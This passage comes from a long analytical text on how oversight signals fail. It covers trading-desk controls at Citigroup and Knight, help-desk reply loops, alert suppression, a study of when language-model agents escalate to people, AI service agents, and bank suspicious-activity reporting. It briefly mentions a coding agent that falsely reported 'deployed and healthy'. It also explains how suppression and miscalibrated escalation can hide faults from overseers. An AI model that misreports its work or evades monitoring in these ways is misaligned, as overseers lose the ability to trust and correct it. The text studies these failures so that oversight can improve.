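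The team's e-mail also came too late to stop the sales. Citigroup's unwanted sales averaged about $100 million a minute, so a warning that led the trader to cancel at 9:00 would have prevented roughly $1 billion of them. By 9:31 there was nothing left to cancel, though the e-mail could still help an investigation.

### Limits that work without a reader

The hard blocks cancelled $248 billion of orders, more than half the basket, while the trader was overriding every other warning. They accounted for 65 of the 711 lines. The trader hadn't read those lines, but the blocks worked anyway because whoever set the limits had already decided what should happen when an order exceeded them.

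They stopped only part of the basket because the main limit was $2 billion per order. The 291 orders that got past it averaged about $670 million each, whereas the trader had intended about $166,000 each. The London desk also had no hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013. By the time of the incident, that block was set at $4 billion and would have cancelled the whole basket.

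Automatic limits can interrupt legitimate trading, so firms have a reason to loosen them in difficult conditions and may forget to tighten them again. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after an order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the threshold for more than two years, and on 2 May 2022 the control suspended only eight orders.

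A limit can also stop working without anyone noticing. In January 2021 Citigroup removed some duplicate checks from its order router, and a software bug also disabled the router's protection against repeated orders. That May, the router generated more than a million orders for a single stock, at about 600 a second. The staff monitoring it saw no alerts because the control that would have triggered them was off. The exchange spotted the problem. A lack of alerts from a hard block is reassuring only if someone has recently tested the block.

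### Was the danger clear at the time?

The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the disaster if it had made the e-mails part of its monitoring. John Allspaw, an engineer who works on large web systems, objects to this reasoning in Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*. Investigators know the outcome, so they can pick out the one message that mattered. The people involved didn't know it, and they had other goals and other things to watch. Allspaw argues that investigators looking back from any outage can find missed warning signs, and that engineers everywhere receive alerts they reasonably take for background noise. In his view, the SEC's order shows which rules Knight broke but doesn't explain why its staff acted as they did.

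Later accounts have tended to make the staff look more careless than the evidence supports. For instance, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the e-mails as "automated alerts" that "went untreated". That suggests people ignored an alarm, but Knight had never set the messages up as alarms.

One way to test the objection is to check what other messages the same inboxes were receiving. The public record doesn't include this information for Knight. Allspaw asks whether the system had sent these e-mails before and whether the recipients trusted them, but the SEC provides no figures on either point.

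Suppose, as an invented example, that one morning in 500 begins with a dangerous router fault and that a fault always produces e-mails like Knight's. If staff also receive rejection messages on nine normal mornings out of ten, receiving them raises the chance of a fault only from 0.2% to 0.22%. But if the words "Power Peg disabled" appear on just one normal morning in 1,000, seeing them raises it to about 67%. Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier, so the phrase was probably rare even if rejection messages were common. Someone glancing at the inbox could easily have missed the difference, but a simple program that looked for new error messages would have caught it.

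Reading every message might not have been practical either. If the group received 1,000 messages a day and spent ten minutes on each, the work would take about 21 people. Computer security teams face a similar problem because many of their alerts are false. *Breaking the Target* (2017) describes how the retailer Target's monitoring team took no action on accurate malware warnings.

The objection is less convincing for the period after the market opened. By then Knight's staff knew something was badly wrong, and they didn't need hindsight to see the point of searching for recent errors that mentioned the router. If they had found the words "Power Peg", they would have had a reason not to go back to the old code. Still, returning to the last working version is a normal response to a failed update, as Allspaw points out. People under that much pressure also may not think to search messages they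 usually ignore.

Staff may also have had reason to believe the update had worked. *The Knight Capital Disaster*, a second- or third-hand account that draws on people who worked there, describes an installation script that failed to connect to one server but still reported success. The account gives the number of servers as ten instead of eight, so its details should be treated with caution. If it is right about the script, the technician received a false status report like the coding agent's "deployed and healthy".

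The regulators' findings give more detail about what staff normally saw at Citigroup. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader on the same desk explained that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. People learn to dismiss a warning that usually turns out to be harmless, so the quick override in 2022 was predictable. In 2018 the monitoring tool also did not rank alerts by size, and staff dealt with them one after another. The regulators do not make clear whether Citigroup had changed this by 2022.

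These details support Allspaw's argument about the trader, but they weaken it as a defence of the firm. In August 2020 Citigroup's own auditors reported that nobody was checking whether overrides of soft limits in this system were appropriate, and warned that mistaken orders could disrupt the market. The same month, the Prudential Regulation Authority wrote to firms about the importance of automatic blocks on large trades. Both warnings concerned the weakness that mattered in 2022, and people with the authority to fix it had received them well in advance.

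Even so, management received mixed audit findings. In November 2020 the auditors gave a poor overall rating to the desk that would later cover for the absent team, but judged its monitoring of alerts effective. Citigroup added a $4 billion hard block on baskets in London 11 days after the incident, nine years after its New York desk had first used one. The two regulators' fines totalled £61.6 million, according to the Bank of England.

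## Automatic tickets, automatic replies and AI help desks

Knight's e-mails went to people who had no duty to read them. Many organisations guard against that by turning each warning or request into a *ticket*, a numbered record with an owner, a history and a status such as "open" or "closed". A help desk opens one when a customer writes in, and monitoring software can open one when a server slows down. A manager can count the open tickets to see how much work is left. The count is a fair guide as long as people decide which problems need a ticket and when they are solved, but software now often makes both decisions.

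### Two help desks in a loop

The oldest form of the problem does not require AI. *Email reply loop with another helpdesk* (Moyle, 2024) describes a case from October 2024 in which an employee e-mailed another organisation's help desk and copied in their own. The other desk's software opened a ticket and sent an acknowledgement to the copied address. The employee's own help desk treated the acknowledgement as a new request, opened a ticket and sent its standard thank-you, which the other desk also treated as a new request. The loop created about 30 tickets before staff switched off the program that read incoming mail.

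All 30 tickets came from one e-mail, so their number showed only how long the loop had run. Moyle deleted the tickets and messages, hoping that would help, so none were left when the software's supplier asked to examine them.

Moyle worried about what would have happened over a weekend. Colton (2020), in *Two Ticketing Systems Auto Replying Endlessly*, describes a loop that opened a ticket every two minutes and had passed 420 tickets by morning, which implies that it had run for about 14 hours. At that rate, a loop that started at 5 p.m. on a Friday would open 1,920 tickets by 9 a.m. on Monday.

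### The remedy in RFC 3834

Mail administrators have known how to prevent such loops for more than 20 years. In *Cascading Autoresponder Loops*, Woodhouse (2002) replied to a user who regularly received about 300 automatic messages in ten minutes. He advised sending automatic replies with the empty return address that mail systems use for error messages, and never automatically replying to a message that has one. The internet standard RFC 3834, Moore's *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (2004), includes the same advice among four main safeguards.

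1. Mark automatic messages. A program that answers a message adds a line to the header, "Auto-Submitted: auto-replied". A program that sends messages unprompted, such as a nightly report, uses "auto-generated" instead.

2. Do not answer marked messages. A program that finds either mark should not send an automatic reply.

3. Limit replies to each sender. An out-of-office program should not send the same person the same reply more than once in several days, and Moore recommends seven days as the default.

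4. Leave the return address empty, and never reply to an empty one.

In Moyle's case, the first two steps would have ended the exchange at the other desk's first acknowledgement. If the other desk had respected marks but not marked its own messages, the loop would have ended one message later, when Moyle's desk sent a marked reply. An organisation that takes both steps therefore avoids endless loops with any desk that takes at least one of them. The seven-day limit would not have helped, because Moore applies it to absence notices and similar replies. A help desk presumably has to acknowledge every request, even if one customer sends three in a day.

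The mark helps a receiver tell whether the sender is reacting to the receiver's own output, which is one of the four questions for any channel. It does not show whether the message matters. An e-mailed warning about a failing disk should carry "auto-generated", so a help desk that discarded all marked mail would lose the warning.

Some software ignores the standard. JHarlowe (2025), in *autoresponder emails from customers creating ticket loops*, reports loops that continued with a filter for automatic replies switched on. Help-desk platforms therefore add cruder limits. Zendesk accepts 20 e-mails an hour from one sender, suspends the next 20 and rejects the rest. The 21st message in Colton's loop would presumably have received no reply, ending the loop after about 40 minutes. But a loop with one message every four minutes would stay under the limit and could open 360 tickets a day. Zendesk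 also warns that the limit fails when the other system uses a new address for each message.

Such a limit can also block genuine messages. Customers commenting on Cusick's *About mail loops and Zendesk email* describe clients who send more than 20 near-identical e-mails because they have that many things to report, and one company spends many hours recovering suspended messages. Messages beyond 40 an hour leave no suspended ticket to recover. A sender with an unusual amount to report is therefore most likely to lose messages.

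### A ticket that no person handles

Suppose an online shop's monitoring software opens a ticket when the payment service has used 90% of its memory. Other alerts arrive from the checkout and order pages within a minute, and a second program adds them to the same ticket. A script restarts the payment service, memory use falls, and the ticket closes three minutes after it opened. Some systems go further and write the repair script themselves. *A Survey of AIOps in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers the use of AI in running computer systems, puts this at the top of its five levels of automated repair.

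People once learned something at each of these steps. The person who reported the fault knew what had stopped working for customers. The person sorting the tickets might have remembered that the same service failed the day before, and the engineer would have wondered why the memory kept filling up. Before closing the ticket, someone could have asked the customer whether the repair had worked. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) describes a later stage in which staff hold a debrief, propose a lasting fix and, in the best cases, update the documentation. Few teams would hold a debrief about a ticket that software opened and closed overnight.

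The usual statistics can make this loss look like progress. Suppose the payment service needs restarting six times a day, which produces 180 three-minute tickets a month. Staff also handle 20 other tickets that take five hours each, so the average closing time is about 33 minutes. If an engineer then finds and fixes the memory fault, the 180 tickets disappear and the average rises to five hours, so a manager judged on closing times would appear to be doing nine times worse.

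When software both opens and closes tickets, the ticket count measures how often rules fired and how a program grouped the results. The time to close a ticket measures how long the rule's condition lasted. Neither shows whether the cause is still there or whether any customer noticed. Faults in the ticket software can also distort the count. Zendesk's *Service Incident October 22 2025 Multiple pods Issues with AI Agent tickets* (2025) lists remedies that include preventing duplicate tickets and adding monitoring to catch problems before they affect customers.

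### Millions of alerts, hundreds of incidents

Companies automate this work because monitoring produces far more alerts than people can read. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) studied a large internet company with more than 200 systems and 200,000 alert rules. Four of the systems produced about 10.7 million alerts in nine days, and the records for the same period contain 618 incidents. That is about 17,000 alerts per incident, but the ratio is not a false-alarm rate because one incident can set off many genuine alerts.

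Many of the alerts had nothing to do with failures, and some systems produced tens of thousands a day without failing. Engineers had set some thresholds so low that ordinary use crossed them, and scheduled restarts set off a burst of alerts every night.

Repeated alerts add to the load. *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems* (2022) describes a morning at Huawei Cloud with 2,751 alerts in five hours. A single repeated warning made up around 30% of the alerts in each hour. Of 18 on-call engineers interviewed, 17 said such floods of alerts greatly fatigued them.

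In computer security, the share of alerts that need action can be tiny. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks. On the quietest days, that is two or three attacks among 24,000 alerts, which an analyst would need 400 hours to check at one minute each.

### What grouping and suppression can hide

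*Grouping* collects alerts that seem to share a cause into one ticket. It suits cloud systems because their services depend on each other, so a failure in one can spread to others, as *Knowledge-aware Alert Aggregation in Large-scale Cloud Systems* (2024) explains. If a storage service fails, the databases that rely on it soon fail too, and one ticket about storage is more useful than a hundred about databases. But if one of those databases also has an unrelated fault, its alert looks like part of the storage failure and may close with the rest of the group when storage recovers.

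*Suppression* keeps an alert from reaching anyone. Yu and colleagues tested one method that drops an alert if a similar one appeared in the previous minute, and another that keeps one representative from each cluster. These methods removed 87% to 91% of alerts, including some that belonged to real incidents.

The team's own system removed about 95% of alerts and kept more of the important ones. It adds an imaginary alert that fires every minute, then treats real alerts that often occur alongside it as noise. This catches alerts that fire almost constantly because their thresholds are badly set. But an unfixed fault can also trigger alerts constantly, so the system could filter out a serious problem because it had lasted so long.

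The test might not have revealed such a mistake, because Yu and colleagues used engineers' incident reports to decide which alerts were important. If a flood of alerts had hidden a fault from the engineers, they would not have reported it, and a filter could have discarded the alerts about it without lowering its score.

Even a 95% cut leaves each of the four systems with an average of about 15,000 alerts a day, or roughly 10 a minute. A language model therefore summarises what remains and sends nothing when it judges that no action is needed. Engineers keep more control over the alert rules. They accepted 375 of the 1,174 changes the software proposed.

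Suppression also tends to build up. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied a public collection of attack-detection rules, to which maintainers add exclusions to stop false alarms. Maintainers added exclusions 5.4 times as often as they withdrew them, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later. Citigroup's loosened trading control had a similar history. Each exclusion may be reasonable, but as they build up, a lack of alerts becomes less reassuring, and the overseer sees only that there are fewer alerts.

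### When an AI agent decides whether to escalate

For each ticket, an AI agent decides whether to act or pass the case to a person. This decision is less visible than a suppression rule, which an engineer can read to see what it excludes. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) measured how eight language models make this decision.

The researchers took cases from records of real human decisions. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, or which of two films a person would prefer. A fifth set of cases, moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, served as a check, and the models escalated most of them. Each case came with a hint from a simple statistical model and the hint's accuracy, such as a note that 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700 got their loans.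 The model made a prediction, then chose to act on it or escalate. The researchers compared cases with different stated accuracies to see how reliable a prediction had to be before each model would act on it.

#### The best threshold

The right choice depends on two costs. Let p be the agent's chance of being right, E the cost of a wrong action and H the cost of a human review. Acting costs (1 − p) × E on average, and escalating costs H whether or not the agent was right. Acting is therefore cheaper when

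(1 − p) × E < H, or equivalently p > 1 − H/E

If a wrong refund costs £20 and a review costs £5, the agent should act without review when its chance of being right is above 75%. If the error costs £100, the threshold is 95%. In the £20 case, an agent that overestimates its accuracy by ten percentage points will act whenever its true chance of being right is above 65%, including on cases it should escalate. The rule also assumes that the reviewer is always right, which a tired reviewer with a long queue may not be.

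#### Different thresholds in the same family

When the models had no information about costs, they behaved very differently from one another. The table gives the stated accuracy at which each model would escalate half its cases. Each model mostly escalates below that level and mostly acts above it.

| Developer | One model | Another model |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5-9B: 56% | Qwen3.5-397B: 81% |
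| OpenAI | GPT-5-nano: 91% | GPT-5-mini: 53% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick: 92% | Llama 3.3 70B: over 100% |
| Mistral | Mixtral 8x7B: over 100% | Mistral Small 24B: 85% |

A figure over 100% means that, on the researchers' fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if the hint were certain. Caution did not consistently rise or fall with model size, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. The figures come from straight lines fitted to uneven data, so small differences mean little, but the 38-point gap between two OpenAI models is hard to dismiss.

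The models also misjudged their own accuracy. Without hints, they escalated as if they expected to be right 76% to 97% of the time, depending on the model, when their actual accuracy averaged 75% to 80%. GPT-5-mini's implied average of 80% was close to its actual 78% only because its errors cancelled out. It underestimated itself by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated itself by up to 27 points on toxic comments.

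#### One escalation, two meanings

Suppose two agents are equally good at the same 1,000 tickets. Each has a 95% chance of being right on 700 of them, 80% on another 200 and 50% on the last 100. One escalates a ticket when its chance of being right is below 56%, as the smaller Qwen model does, and the other when it is below 91%, as GPT-5-nano does.

| | Threshold of 56% | Threshold of 91% |
|---|---|---|
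| Tickets escalated | 100 | 300 |
| Chance the agent was wrong, if it escalated | 50% | 30% |
| Chance the agent was wrong, if it acted | 8.3% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio of an escalation | 7 | 3 |
| Total cost if an error costs as much as 4 reviews | 400 reviews | 440 reviews |
| Total cost if an error costs as much as 10 reviews | 850 reviews | 650 reviews |

An escalation from the bolder agent is stronger evidence that the agent would have made a mistake, but its decision not to escalate is less reassuring. Which agent is cheaper depends on the cost of an error. If a company replaced the cautious agent with the bolder one, escalations would fall by two-thirds even though the tickets were just as hard.

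Other software can also change the number of escalations. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system in which signals from the conversation can trigger a proposal to hand off to a person, but a fixed policy determines whether the hand-off goes ahead. A supervisor would need to know both the agent's threshold and the policy to interpret the escalations that arrive.

#### What corrected the models

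DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then treated an error as four times as bad as an escalation and counted how often the models made the choice this weighting recommends. The smaller Qwen model did so in 62% of cases. Telling it about the weighting raised this only to 64%, and letting it reason at length made no difference, but doing both raised it to 79%. GPT-5-mini rose from 65% to 76% when told about the weighting, to 73% when given more reasoning, and to 87% with both.

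The researchers got even better results by training the smaller Qwen model on worked answers showing how to take the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of escalating. The trained model adapted to different costs and made almost no mistakes, even on the film choices, which were not in its training data.

The model needed the hint to succeed. Without one, it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. When an error counted as four times as bad as an escalation, only 48% to 68% of its choices were right. The training had taught it to apply the rule but not to recognise when it was likely to be wrong. Real tickets seldom come with an accuracy figure, so a company would have to estimate one for each type of ticket from cases whose outcome it has checked.

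### What happened after AI agents closed the chat

Evidence from working service desks shows how much a closed case can leave out. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao in August 2024. Alibaba randomly chose which of 647 service workers would supervise an AI agent on standard requests. The agent handled 11,069 chats. Monitoring software escalated 44% because the request was beyond the agent and 9% because the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful. Supervisors took over another 12% on their own initiative, and the agent finished the remaining 35% alone.

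Chats the agent finished alone took about half as long as similar chats that people handled. (The paper gives a reduction of 64.6%, but that is a difference in logarithms, equivalent to about 48%.) Customers rated the agent's chats 0.86 points lower on a five-point scale, but were no more likely to return with the same issue within a week. Wang and colleagues think the lower ratings have more to do with the agent's manner than with its solutions. That is plausible, but customers who have given up don't return either, and customers rated only 17% of all chats in the experiment.

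A closed chat was weak evidence that the issue had been solved, even when a person closed it. People handled the great majority of the 680,676 chats in the experiment, and 43% of all the chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days.

The escalations for frustration tended to come late in the chat. Those customers were six percentage points more likely to return and gave ratings 0.93 points lower than customers in comparable chats. Some of that gap is probably because the software picked out customers who were already unhappy, while the comparison group included many who were not. Workers also put less effort into these chats after taking over, sending about nine messages on average, compared with ten after a technical escalation. Supervisors who stepped in on their own judgement did so earlier, and their customers were, if anything, less likely to return.

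A more recent trial had better results. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that answers questions about a referral programme with the company's existing scripted bot. Over eight days, the share of conversations that closed without a human operator rose from 63.3% to 80.8%. The team acknowledges that a closed conversation is not necessarily resolved, so it also tracked repeat contacts within 48 hours, which fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. Expert reviewers found errors in 9.3% of the agent's conversations and 25.9% of the bot's. The higher closure rate came with better service in this trial, although the comparison was with an older bot and not with people.

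An earlier trial of candidate agents shows why the reviews were necessary. Two versions closed similar shares of conversations without an operator (82.2% and 84.4%), but reviewers found critical errors in 3.1% of the first version's conversations and 0.9% of the second's.

The project also relied on knowledge from the people who answered customers. Stoianov and colleagues checked 8,680 factual claims in operators' past replies and could fully verify only about three-quarters of them from the documents and records available to the agent. Editors and developers used the remaining claims to find missing rules and customer data. As the agent closes more conversations, operators will write fewer replies that could expose such gaps.

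Customers' behaviour can reveal failures that an agent's records miss. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026), a set of checks flagged problems in 55 of 107 sessions with an AI agent, but the check on the record of the agent's actions flagged only six. Users repeated their request in the next message after 51.5% of failed turns and 12.6% of successful ones, which gives a repeated request a likelihood ratio of about four as evidence of failure. A help desk can count these repeats even if the agent marked every session as complete.

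## Banks' reports of suspicious transactions

In a *suspicious activity report*, a bank or similar firm tells the government that a customer's transactions may involve crime. The main target is *money laundering*, which usually means moving the proceeds of crime so that they look legitimate. The authorities can fine a bank for failing to send a report but not for sending one that turns out to be wrong. Banks therefore have an incentive to report more, unlike an AI help desk, which can look better by escalating less.

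In the United States, firms including banks, casinos, stockbrokers, insurers and money-transfer companies send reports of suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury agency that shares them with investigators. Firms also have to report cash transactions above $10,000, even when they don't suspect the customer. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Előd Takáts, 2006) explains that launderers can get round that rule by making several smaller deposits. The US therefore introduced the suspicious activity report in 1996, which deliberately leaves the meaning of "suspicious" vague.

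Firms that fall short can face large fines. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in the year to September 2025, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Bank of America was then fined $1.2 billion for failures over illicit finance (Meizlish, *Bank of America Hit With Historic $1.2 Billion Fine*, 2026). The formal offence is often poor procedures for detecting and reporting suspicious activity, but Takáts argues that in practice regulators judge those procedures by whether the bank reported the transactions that later looked suspicious.

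### From an alert to a searchable record

Suppose a customer deposits $9,500 in cash on four days of the same week. The bank's monitoring software, which checks transactions against rules and the account's past behaviour, raises an alert. An analyst looks for an innocent explanation, such as a restaurant banking its takings. If the analyst finds none, they write a description of the activity, called the narrative, and file the report. Takáts cites a FinCEN estimate that this took a compliance officer between half an hour and three hours.

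Software can now do much of the analyst's work too. It can rank alerts and gather the account's history, and a language model can draft the narrative in seconds.

The report then enters FinCEN's database. People at 464 agencies can query it with a search tool, and they ran 2.52 million searches in the 2025 fiscal year. Some federal agencies have connected their own systems to the data, and those systems accounted for another 61.38 million searches, or 96% of the total. That averages about two a second, so programs probably ran many of them, and a program looking for a matching name may well be the first to read a bank's report.

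The law still requires people to be responsible for the system. Each firm must name someone to oversee day-to-day compliance, and it must also train its staff and arrange independent tests. According to the proposed rule on govinfo, Congress added that the duty to run the programme must stay with persons in the United States whom regulators can reach. These requirements don't oblige anyone to read every alert or report. After a search finds something, people still decide whether to investigate, and prosecutors and courts decide what happens next.

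### How a higher fine can make reports useless

Takáts built the first formal model of this system and published the final version in 2011. He compares a bank that reports too much to the boy who cried wolf. The model has five steps.

1. A customer makes a transfer, which is either laundering or legitimate.
2. If the bank pays to monitor the transfer, it gets a private signal, high or low, that is usually right.
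3. The bank decides whether to report the transfer. Each report costs money, and a short form can't convey how strong the signal was.
4. The authority decides how often to investigate reported and unreported transfers. Investigations are too expensive to check everything.
5. If the authority uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer.

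Suppose that 100 of 1,000 transfers are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. The signal is high for 90 laundering transfers and 90 legitimate ones. It is low for the other 820, of which 10 are laundering. Monitoring costs $10 per transfer and a report costs $100. Investigations cost enough that the authority carries out 100 of them.

| Fine for each missed case | Transfers reported | Share of reports that are right | Laundering cases caught |
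|---|---|---|---|
| Below about $3,100 | 0 | – | 10 |
| About $25,500 to $672,400 | 180 | 50% | 45 |
| Above $672,400 | 1,000 | 10% | 10 |

With a very low fine, the bank saves money by not monitoring at all, and the authority has to pick transfers at random. In the middle range, the bank monitors and reports only the high signals. The authority then investigates half of the reported transfers and about 1.2% of the others, and catches more than four times as much laundering with the same number of investigations. (Between $3,100 and $25,500 the model has no stable outcome. Good reports would lead the authority to check fewer unreported transfers, and the bank would then have less reason to monitor.)

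The bank changes its behaviour again when it becomes worth reporting a transfer with a low signal. That happens when

chance of laundering × chance of investigation × fine > cost of a report

Both chances are 10 in 820, so the bank is fined for about one in 6,724 such transfers that it doesn't report. With a $500,000 fine, not reporting a transfer costs the bank $74 on average, less than the $100 cost of a report. With a $1 million fine, the average rises to $149, so the bank reports all 1,000 transfers. The likelihood ratio of a report then falls to 1, from 9, and the authority is back to picking transfers at random. The bank spends $110,000, compared with $28,000 when its reports were useful.

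#### Lower fines and a charge for each report

Takáts mainly proposes reducing fines to a level that gives banks a reason to monitor but not to report everyone. Regulators could also promise banks with good reporting records that they won't be fined for a period. He also suggests charging a fee for each report, because every unnecessary report makes the others less useful. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, which would preserve the incentive without adding to banks' total costs.

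He also concludes that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. The authority will then investigate more, which already makes a missed report riskier for the bank.

In the model, if software cuts the cost of a report from $100 to $10, the bank starts reporting everyone when the fine reaches $67,240 instead of $672,400. If a report costs $1, no fine works, because the bank needs a fine of at least $9,275 to make monitoring worthwhile but reports everyone once the fine exceeds $6,724. Takáts warned in 2006 that technology was likely to make reporting cheaper and could cause this problem. A $99 fee on each $1 report would bring the bank's cost back to $100 and restore the original threshold.

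Better detection has the opposite effect. If software raises the accuracy of the signal from 90% to 95% while reports still cost $100, the fine can rise to nearly $3 million before the bank reports everyone. The effect of a bank's new software therefore depends on whether it finds suspicious customers more accurately or only makes reports about them cheaper to write.

Investigators can sometimes tell a strong suspicion from a weak one in current reports, because banks write narratives and sometimes label the reason for filing. Takáts's assumption that they can't is therefore too pessimistic. About 80% of reports on cannabis businesses carry a label meaning that the bank noticed nothing suspicious beyond the type of business, according to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025). Those reports add to the total, but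 an investigator can easily exclude them. Outside such categories, a bank that files to protect itself has little reason to admit that its suspicion is weak.

### Evidence for and against the model

Takáts cites US data showing that reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Fines also rose, but prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN warned of *defensive filing*, in which banks report transactions to avoid trouble with regulators, whether or not they find them suspicious.

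FinCEN's warning is better evidence than the totals, because prosecutors could have brought fewer cases for many other reasons, including a change of priorities after the attacks of September 2001. The timing is also a problem, since prosecutions started to fall before FinCEN began fining banks in 2002, although fines from all sources had already risen sixfold between 1996 and 2001.

Italian data count against a simple version of the argument. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks. Inspected banks filed more reports afterwards, especially if the authority then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This doesn't refute Takáts, whose model also predicts that pressure improves reporting at first,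 but it shows that a rise in filings does not by itself mean that banks are crying wolf.

US filings are still rising. FinCEN counted 4.3 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2022 and 4.8 million in fiscal year 2025. *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (Forvis Mazars, 2026) gives a lower total of 4.1 million for calendar year 2025, but also finds an increase of 8%. About 450 people could read 4.8 million reports in a year if they spent ten minutes on each. The government could afford to hire them, but it could not investigate everyone named in the reports.

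#### How much investigators use

According to FinCEN's review, about 20,000 of the suspicious activity reports from 2025, or 0.4% of the year's total, named people under investigation across five FBI programmes. Other agencies also have access to the reports, so the overall share must be higher, but it can't be calculated from these figures. The review has no figure for the share of reports that a person opens, or for how many monitoring alerts prove false.

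The US tax service's criminal investigators report that 11.7% of the cases they opened in 2025 originated in a filing by a bank or other firm, usually a suspicious activity report. At least one filing about the main subject existed in 88.6% of new cases, which suggests that filings more often support a case that began some other way. Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* quotes a different emphasis from the investigators' chief, Guy Ficco, who called such data "often the first signal that something isn't right".

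The 88.6% figure is less impressive than it looks because it includes routine cash reports. Firms filed 21.5 million of these that year, and two-thirds of the main subjects had one. To judge what a filing reveals, an overseer would need to know how many similar people who are not under investigation also have one.

Investigations may also prompt some filings. In 2025, FinCEN sent firms 1,065 requests to look for suspects' accounts and received more than 64,000 positive responses. A bank that learns investigators are interested in a customer has an obvious reason to file a report. If it does, the report and the investigation look like independent grounds for suspicion, even though the bank was partly reacting to the investigators.

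Of about 1,400 database users who completed a FinCEN survey, 91% found the data valuable and 90% said it helped them identify new leads. FinCEN cautions that the low response rate may limit the usefulness of these results. People who get little from the database are probably less likely to respond.

### Reports that become useful years later

In Takáts's model, a report has to draw attention to a customer immediately to be useful. Defenders of wide reporting can reply that an unread report may still help years later, when somebody searches for a name, an address or a type of fraud.

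In September 2026 FinCEN published an analysis of 33,904 reports, some of them three years old, and linked them to about $12.7 billion in suspected investment scams, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly (2026 Q3)* (2026). A single bank might have seen only a customer sending money to a stranger, but analysts with reports from many banks could see that the strangers' accounts belonged to the same scheme. The 37 prosecutions nominated for FinCEN's 2025 awards drew on 16,172 reports, or about 440 each.

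The argument about dilution is weaker when investigators search the reports later, because they bring separate information, such as a name from an informant. A million irrelevant reports do little harm if none of them mentions that name. A report that does mention it only needs accurate facts about accounts and payments to be useful, even if the bank filed it defensively and it doesn't show that the customer is suspicious.

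This defence harms innocent customers. If banks reported everyone, the database would be a government copy of their customer records, and finding a person in it would be no evidence against them. Takáts mentions that a bank wrongly reported Bob Dole, a former leader of the US Senate, for money laundering.

A search years later also comes too late to stop a payment. FinCEN runs a separate programme to recover stolen money quickly, which took only 392 referrals in 2025. Foreign partners froze $182 million of the $363 million involved and returned $95.5 million to victims.

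Trends in the database also need careful interpretation. FinCEN analysed 67,540 reports associated with suspected human smuggling and found that their number fell by 62% in 2025. Smuggling may have declined, but money-transfer companies filed about 97% of those reports, so a change in how a few large companies monitor customers could also have had a big effect. Even an outage can affect the count. In November 2026 US regulators promised not to penalise banks that missed reports because of a service disruption, according to Newsroom America.

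### The proposed US reform

In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed a "fundamental reform" of firms' anti-money-laundering programmes, replacing a 2024 proposal. The new proposal would let firms concentrate on higher-risk activity. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026), FinCEN accepts that firms can't detect and report everything. Three banking regulators issued matching proposals at the same time, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. Morrison Foerster explains that the Federal Reserve's version would focus enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures rather than isolated or technical ones.

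This only partly resembles Takáts's advice to reduce fines, because a bank considers both the chance of a fine and its size. If regulators punish half as many failures but double the average fine, the bank has as much reason to over-report as before. Recent penalties have been large. Besides the Bank of America fine, FinCEN fined UBS's US brokerage $125 million in August 2026, the agency's largest penalty against a broker-dealer.

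The proposal was not yet final in late October, when *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) described a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker. FinCEN has proposed that the rule take effect 12 months after it is finalized.

The proposal encourages AI but doesn't settle how firms should use it to write reports. FinCEN would count effective use of "artificial intelligence, federated learning, or other advanced monitoring tools" in a bank's favour, according to Paul Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* (2026), but that passage is about monitoring, not writing reports. The consultancy K2 Integrity lists how to deploy AI effectively among the areas the proposal does not cover, along with changes to suspicious activity reports and more openness about how investigators use those reports.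 Banks therefore have a reason to buy AI tools, but the proposal wouldn't tell them whether the resulting reports had helped anyone, although Congress asked for more regular feedback to banks when it passed the underlying law.

A smaller change could prevent some mistaken reports. In September 2026 regulators confirmed that banks may ask customers about the purpose of a payment or the source of their money, as long as they don't reveal that a report exists. The restaurant owner in the earlier example could then explain the four deposits before the bank filed a report.

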